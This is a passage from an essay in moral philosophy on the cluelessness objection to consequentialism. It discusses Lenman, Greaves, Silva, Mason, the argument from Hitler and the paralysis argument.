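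Lenman goes on to challenge the idea that anyone who cares about results should be guided by expected value (p. 360). It would be a strange guide if the aim were to maximize the chance of choosing the best act, but an example of Frank Jackson's shows that this is a bad aim. In the version Feldman uses, Dr. Jill can give her patient John a treatment that is sure to cure him but has some uncomfortable side effects. Of two other treatments, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. If the safe treatment is worth 90, a complete cure 100, and death −1,000, each risky treatment has an expected value of −450. She should therefore choose the safe one, even though she is certain that it is not the best of the three.

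The example rules out one rival to expected value but does not explain what is good about expected value itself. The usual explanation is that people who maximise it do better in the long run. A million independent choices like the man's would have an expected total gain of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000,000, and so about an 84 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Pruss (2014) objects that this kind of argument has no bearing on a choice that we face only once. It also supports a policy of maximising expected value rather than any particular act, so he thinks that anyone who finds it convincing should be a rule consequentialist. The numbers support his objection, since hardly anyone makes a million such choices, and if the standard deviation of each choice were a million, it would take a trillion of them to reach the same 84 per cent.

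If rightness depends on actual consequences and expected value is only a decision procedure, nobody can tell whether following it will turn out best, which is equally true of any other procedure. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout suggests that there may be independent grounds for making expected value the criterion of rightness instead. Consequentialists who do this no longer need to predict actual consequences to answer Lenman, but they have to explain why rightness should depend on the agent's evidence when what they ultimately care about is how things go.

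Burch-Brown thinks we can know the tendencies of certain patterns of action, and she is happier to talk about policies. She recommends strategies based on the better patterns, where a strategy might be a rule, a character trait or a direct attempt to maximise expected utility. The argument relies on the law of large numbers. Nobody can predict one roll of a die, but the average of a thousand rolls will almost certainly be close to 3.5, because the tiny influences on each roll cancel out. Burch-Brown notes that this works only for events we can usefully treat as having an underlying probability distribution, and that it is hard to specify when we can do so.

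Appealing to the tendencies of types of act improves on judging acts one by one, since it explains how a tendency can exist even though single results are unpredictable. But the tendencies are hard to discover. People have watched dice for centuries, and they have some idea of what honesty or kindness leads to over a few decades, but nobody has compared the thousand-year results of a large sample of kind acts with those of unkind ones. The tendencies we know about are therefore mostly in the visible effects. To extend them to the whole future, we have to assume that the invisible effects do not tend the other way, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to types of act.

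### When there are reasons on both sides

Sometimes we have reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would be substantially better, other reasons to think that the other act's would be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and contrasts it with simple cluelessness, as in the roadside case, where nothing favours either act.

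Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. In her slides, she gives the cost of saving a child under five as about $3,000, or $50 for each year of life in full health, so the visible benefit is about 60 years of healthy life. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both because they may have children of their own and because parents respond to lower child mortality. It may also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves, or make a country richer, which could in turn affect the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks these effects almost certainly add up to more than 60 years of healthy life, and that we do not know whether they are good or bad, perhaps even in expectation.

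The donor cannot appeal to symmetry to cancel the knock-on effects here, because the arguments that the world has too many people do not mirror the arguments that it has too few. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad set of knock-on effects is 6,000 years of healthy life, and a reasonable donor could put p − q, the change that donating makes to the probability of the good set, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The knock-on effects then contribute anything from −600 to 600 years in expectation, so the 60 years of visible benefit cannot settle whether donating has the higher expected value.

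Greaves considers representing such a donor by a whole set of probability functions instead of a single one. Giving has the higher expected value on some of them and keeping the money has it on others. She compares three rules for what the donor may then do:

- On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function, so the donor may do either.
- On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function, so both giving and keeping are wrong.
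- On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

Under the liberal rule, the donor is like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good options, and most of us in that position would simply pick one. Greaves thinks the third rule comes closest to explaining why would-be donors feel so much worse than that. But she is unsure how seriously to take the feeling, because choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage it without paralysis. Perhaps a rational donor should also just settle on one set of credences and act on them, since an account that leaves it open whether to give people bednets may leave it equally open whether to take them away, and few of us are that uncertain about taking them away.

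Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The roadside case does look less simple on closer inspection, because stopping and walking on are not symmetrical. Passers-by who see the man help may become a little kinder, and this might spread. Or the old lady may come to rely on strangers and have an accident when none are around. These are weak reasons of different kinds, and with a million units at stake, a difference in credence of more than one in a million would outweigh the benefit of helping her.

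One way to save the distinction between simple and complex ignorance is to apply it to effects rather than acts. Almost every act changes who is conceived, and nothing suggests that the children who result from stopping to help the old lady will be better or worse than those who result from walking on. Our ignorance of these effects is simple, whether the act is donating bednets or helping an old lady, and this is the kind of ignorance that Lenman's story about Richard and Angie illustrates. The spread of kindness and the growth of populations are systematic effects, and our ignorance about these may be complex whatever we do. Systematic effects are probably much larger than the visible benefit of a donation. They could be smaller than the good that the man at the roadside does the old lady, but he would need evidence about how far a small kindness spreads to be sure.

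## Does the objection refute consequentialism, and does it spare other moral theories?

Under objective consequentialism, nobody can know whether the man was right to stop for the old lady. Few people would abandon a moral theory over that, because they have no firm view of the case once they consider its effects over the next thousand years. Lenman's argument is harder to dismiss when it concerns an act that everybody is sure was wrong.

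### The argument from Hitler

Starting the Holocaust changed, on an enormous scale, which people were later born. It killed millions of people, many of whom would have had children, and drove others abroad, where they started families with people they would otherwise never have met. If objective consequentialism is true, whether Hitler acted wrongly depends on how the whole resulting future compares with the futures he could have brought about instead. As MIT OpenCourseWare's handout sets out the argument, it is then very nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. But we can tell that he did, so objective consequentialism is false.

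The argument uses our knowledge about Hitler as evidence, much as philosophers test other theories against verdicts on particular cases. It does not require a moral theory to be useful. An objective consequentialist can resist the argument either by explaining how we could have this knowledge even if objective consequentialism is true, or by denying that we have it.

*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions*, a paper directed mainly at rule consequentialists, contains a good answer to the suggestion that we can know the Holocaust was wrong without knowing what made it wrong, just as people knew that rivers contained water long before they knew any chemistry. Suppose Anne knows that a glass contains water, and a reliable chemist tells her that water is H₂O. Normally she is then in a position to know that the glass contains H₂O. If moral knowledge works the same way, anyone who knows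 that the Holocaust was wrong could learn from a reliable source that objective consequentialism is true, and conclude that some alternative would have had better consequences over all time. But nobody can find out about the thirtieth century that way. Learning the theory would more plausibly make someone doubt that the Holocaust was wrong, and they could not then use that verdict to support the theory.

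Denying that we know Hitler acted wrongly is less outrageous than it sounds. We would still know that he meant to murder millions of people and that anyone could foresee their suffering. That is enough to blame him. It also makes his act wrong on the expected-value version of consequentialism, as long as the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. An objective consequentialist can suggest that these are the things we are really certain of when we say that he acted wrongly. The visible loss may also be too large for the invisible effects to reverse the verdict, though that is doubtful if the people whose existence depended on what he did could include another Hitler. In that case the objective consequentialist has to say that the Holocaust might well have been the right thing to do, and most people would reject the theory rather than accept that.

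### Choosing a procedure by its results

An objective consequentialist who treats the theory only as a criterion of rightness still has to choose a decision procedure. Lenman argues that the only reason to favour a procedure would be that following it actually produces the best results, and that we know as little about the results of procedures as about the results of single acts. Choosing the procedure with the higher expected value doesn't help, because that assumes expected value is worth following, which is what the objective consequentialist was supposed to explain.

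One objection, from the handout, is that being largely clueless may be importantly different from being completely clueless. How much this helps depends on how the visible and invisible effects grow over many choices. Suppose, as before, that stopping once is worth 7 and that the difference in invisible effects has a standard deviation of 10,000, so that stopping has about a 50.03 per cent chance of turning out better. Over a lifetime of stopping ten thousand times rather than walking on, the visible benefits add up to 70,000. The standard deviation of the difference in invisible effects may hardly increase, because a single delay is eventually enough to replace the whole future population, and further delays do not make one unknown future differ any more from another. If so, the policy of stopping is ahead by about seven standard deviations and is almost certain to turn out better.

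If the standard deviation is a billion, however, which may be more realistic for a long and populous future, the same policy has only about a 50.003 per cent chance of turning out better. So the calculation supports practices that many people follow over a long time more strongly than it supports one man's resolution. It also leaves out any systematic effects, such as making other people kinder or more dependent on help, which could build up along with the visible ones.

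### Must a moral theory guide us?

Lenman's more general complaint is that consequentialism leaves us without guidance. Mason offers a reason to think that a theory of right action must provide it. She imagines looking through a telescope and seeing someone drowning in a pond a few miles away. A theory of value can imply that it would be bad for this person to drown, but a theory of right action cannot require her to teleport to the pond. Mason proposes that an act can be right or wrong only if we could reasonably hold the agent responsible for it. Since agents are not responsible for consequences they cannot know about or control, such consequences may have no bearing on whether they acted rightly.

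If Mason is right, the objective version of consequentialism has a problem, but consequentialism in general does not. She notes that many consequentialists adopt the expected-value version because they accept the constraint. An objective consequentialist can answer that a person can act wrongly without being to blame. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and it kills a patient who had an undetectable allergy. We can say that the doctor did the wrong thing but that nobody should blame her. Ordinary language allows this, though it also allows us to say that she did the right thing and was unlucky.

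A bolder answer is that something can matter even if we cannot find out how to promote it. Suppose you must pull a lever left or right, and you know only that the fate of the world depends on your choice. It would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world does not matter. Morality cannot help you here because you lack the facts, and a theory that offered guidance anyway would not bring you any closer to saving the world. Similarly, people who believe that determinism rules out free will cannot refute determinism by saying they would like to be free.

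This seems right as a reply to the demand for guidance, but it is less effective against the argument from Hitler, which starts from something we apparently know rather than something we would like to have.

Dorsey compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Metaphysical realists believe that the world exists independently of our minds. If they are right, all our experiences could be illusions, and it is hard to prove that they are not, yet few philosophers conclude that realism is false. Dorsey argues that cluelessness should be no more of a problem for consequentialism than scepticism is for realism, which makes it awkward to accept realism but reject consequentialism on Lenman's grounds. Shiller summarises the proposal as saying that, because we lack evidence about long-term consequences, we can treat unforeseen ones as we treat sceptical scenarios.

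The comparison shows that a theory can be true even if it makes knowledge hard to come by. It gives less support to ignoring the unforeseen consequences. Realists can set aside the possibility that their whole life is an illusion because they generally think it very unlikely, but the man at the roadside should think it almost as likely as not that stopping will turn out worse.

Slater considers whether consequentialists should accept widespread ignorance and insist that it does not count against the truth of their theory. He doubts that this will satisfy many people, but suggests that their dissatisfaction may reveal what they demand from a moral theory. They have little reason to complain if they want only an account of what makes acts right, but much more if they want advice.

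### What the ignorance does to the evidence

Accepting ignorance creates another problem for consequentialists, who support their theory partly by showing that it explains moral verdicts we already believe. Silva argues in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism* that if objective act consequentialism is true, those verdicts cannot serve as evidence for it.

The argument begins with an ordinary lottery. You may be almost certain that your ticket has lost, but many philosophers think you do not know it until you hear the result. A common explanation is that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong, and you would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently. Silva then imagines a lottery in which people choose the winning number. Each day for ten days, one participant picks a digit from 1 to 5 and chooses the next participant. There are about 9.8 million possible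 numbers, and you still do not know that yours will lose.

The long-run results of an act also depend on a chain of other people's choices. Silva's example is the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, in which a gunman killed 23 people. The shooting could easily have helped bring about gun-law reform that prevented many later shootings, or have prevented the birth of a genocidal dictator. Silva is willing to suppose, with Moore and Smart, that such outcomes are very unlikely. Even so, if objective consequentialism is true, we do not know that the shooting was wrong.

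Silva also relies on the view that we are justified in believing something only if we can know it, or at least have reason to think we can. On that view, if objective consequentialism is true, our verdict on the shooting is unjustified and cannot count in the theory's favour. If the theory is false, the verdict may be justified, but then it would support a false theory. The verdict therefore gives anyone who sees this no reason to become more confident in objective consequentialism.

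Many philosophers would reject such strict standards and say that a high credence is enough. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that the shooting made the world worse overall can surely give that some weight. But she can be so confident only if the visible effects are a good guide to the total effects, which Lenman denies. If he is right, her credence should be much closer to 50 per cent, and the verdict is poor evidence even by the less strict standard.

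Consequentialists may recover some evidence from Slater's "closed scenarios", which rule out massive ramification. Silva mentions a similar possibility, since we can stipulate all the consequences of an imaginary act, but he notes a worry that relying on such cases is circular. The evidence also may not favour consequentialism. Suppose that an asteroid will destroy the earth in two hours, and that killing one innocent person now would let five others live through the second hour instead of dying after the first. The consequences are easy to add up and seem to favour the killing, but many people would still think it wrong.

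### Rules and promises

Silva thinks rule consequentialists generally avoid the problem, because they judge an act by a code of rules rather than by the act's own long-term consequences. They judge the code by what would happen if people accepted it. On Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the highest expected value if the great majority of each new generation internalised it.

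*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions* reaches the opposite conclusion, that rule consequentialists are especially vulnerable to the objection. They usually defend their view by arguing that it fits our convictions about particular cases better than its rivals do. In one such case, from Derek Parfit, you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and you can save the child only by crushing a stranger's toe without the stranger's consent. Parfit thinks you may do it. But if rule consequentialism is true, whether you may depends on what would happen if a whole society accepted a rule that allowed it. The paper introduces "Ignorant Ian", who by stipulation knows nothing about the effects of different rules. It is hard to say what the rest of us know about those effects that he doesn't.

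The answer probably depends on the rule. A rule against murder does visible good in every generation that accepts it, so its benefits grow with the length of the future, and we could explain even to Ian why a society without one would be worse. Nobody has comparable evidence about a rule on crushing toes, and the paper points out that the intuitions favouring rule consequentialism over its rivals tend to be even subtler.

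Act consequentialists depend less on such cases, since they usually argue from abstract principles about goodness and maximisation. If those principles are convincing on their own, act consequentialists can also avoid Silva's argument. Contractualists, who judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, are more vulnerable when they let people reject a principle about promises because of its social effects, since ordinary people keep promises without knowing those effects. The paper suggests that its argument favours theories like W. D. Ross's, on which right and wrong depend only on facts that ordinary people can know.

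### How far the problem spreads

Ross held that we have a duty to do good to others as well as duties such as keeping promises, and it is not obvious that ordinary people know how to fulfil the duty to do good. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory gives at least some important weight to good and bad consequences. Suppose the man has promised to be home by six and must weigh the promise against helping the old lady. If all the consequences of helping her count, he cannot complete the comparison, even though he thinks promises matter in their own right. Greaves notes that Smart, Kagan and Mason also saw this as a general problem, whereas Lenman and several of his critics appear to think it affects only consequentialism.

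In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason extends the problem of unforeseeable consequences beyond morality. Someone choosing between the 8:10 train and the 8:20 ignores the possibility that taking the earlier one will avoid an accident or lead to one. Mason admits that we cannot independently justify the principle of indifference, which treats unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out. She compares using it to reasoning from past experience, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson considered part of being rational and so not in need of further justification. If this is right, Lenman cannot deny the principle to consequentialists while relying on it in his own everyday decisions.

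The problem may be worse for some of consequentialism's rivals. *The Paralysis Argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill 2021) starts from the common non-consequentialist view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide benefits. Suppose that driving to the shops will, through its effects on traffic and conceptions, cause one early death and prevent another. A consequentialist can count these as equal. But if causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the harm outweighs the benefit. Staying at home also affects who lives and dies, but those deaths look more like harms we allow than harms we do. So the non-consequentialist seems to have a strong reason to do as little as possible, which is absurd.

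According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Mogensen and MacAskill reject several versions of the natural answer that the driver does not do the harm in the relevant sense, because these deaths result from unpredictable processes and the voluntary acts of other people. Absolute prohibitions on harm do not solve the problem, since almost any act carries some risk of harming somebody. Howard Nye argues that weaker prohibitions, which allow us to kill one person painlessly to save billions from terrible deaths, also fail once we take such distant effects into account.

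### Lenman's alternative

Lenman thinks other theories can escape the objection because they need not treat all consequences alike. The invisible consequences of an act "very plausibly matter too" (p. 364), but he compares them to the consequences of earthquakes and meteor impacts. An earthquake can be a catastrophe without being anybody's moral failing. In the same way, Hitler's crimes were terrible but are irrelevant to assessing the bandit who spared his ancestor. Lenman concludes that we should ordinarily not regard invisible consequences as a moral concern, and he favours theories "broadly Kantian or Aristotelian in spirit".

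Such theories can still take consequences into account. A Kantian might ask whether the man respects the old lady and is willing to help her, and an Aristotelian might ask what a kind and sensible person would do. Both care whether she gets across the road safely. Neither has to start with the aim of making the whole of history go as well as possible and then explain why most of it can be left out. This view fits Mason's point about responsibility and offers a reply to the paralysis argument, since the duty not to harm would cover only harms that the agent could in some way foresee.

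The sealed box that will either cause a genocide or prevent one is a hard case for this view. By Lenman's standard, the direction of the effect is invisible. Yet a decent person would be horrified by the choice, and someone who casually opened the box out of curiosity would show callous disregard for the possible victims. So the consequences do seem to be a moral concern, even if they give you no reason to open the box or leave it shut.

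Lenman could reply that he qualified his claim with "ordinarily". You know that a genocide depends on this particular box, so you know the box matters even though you can't see what is in it, and it may make sense to look for more information. Nobody crossing a road has a comparable warning or anything useful to investigate. But if Lenman means only that we should not blame people for what they could not foresee, consequentialists can agree, since they can judge a person's character separately from the results of her acts. An expected-value consequentialist will also agree that the invisible effects should not change what the man does. She thinks this is because the possibilities balance, whereas Lenman thinks that they were never the man's moral concern.

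The difference matters more when there is some evidence about the distant effects, as there is for a donor deciding whether to pay for bednets. If her duty is to help particular people, she may be able to give without deciding whether a larger population would be better. But a Kantian or an Aristotelian with evidence that her gift may seriously harm others will have to weigh that evidence somehow.
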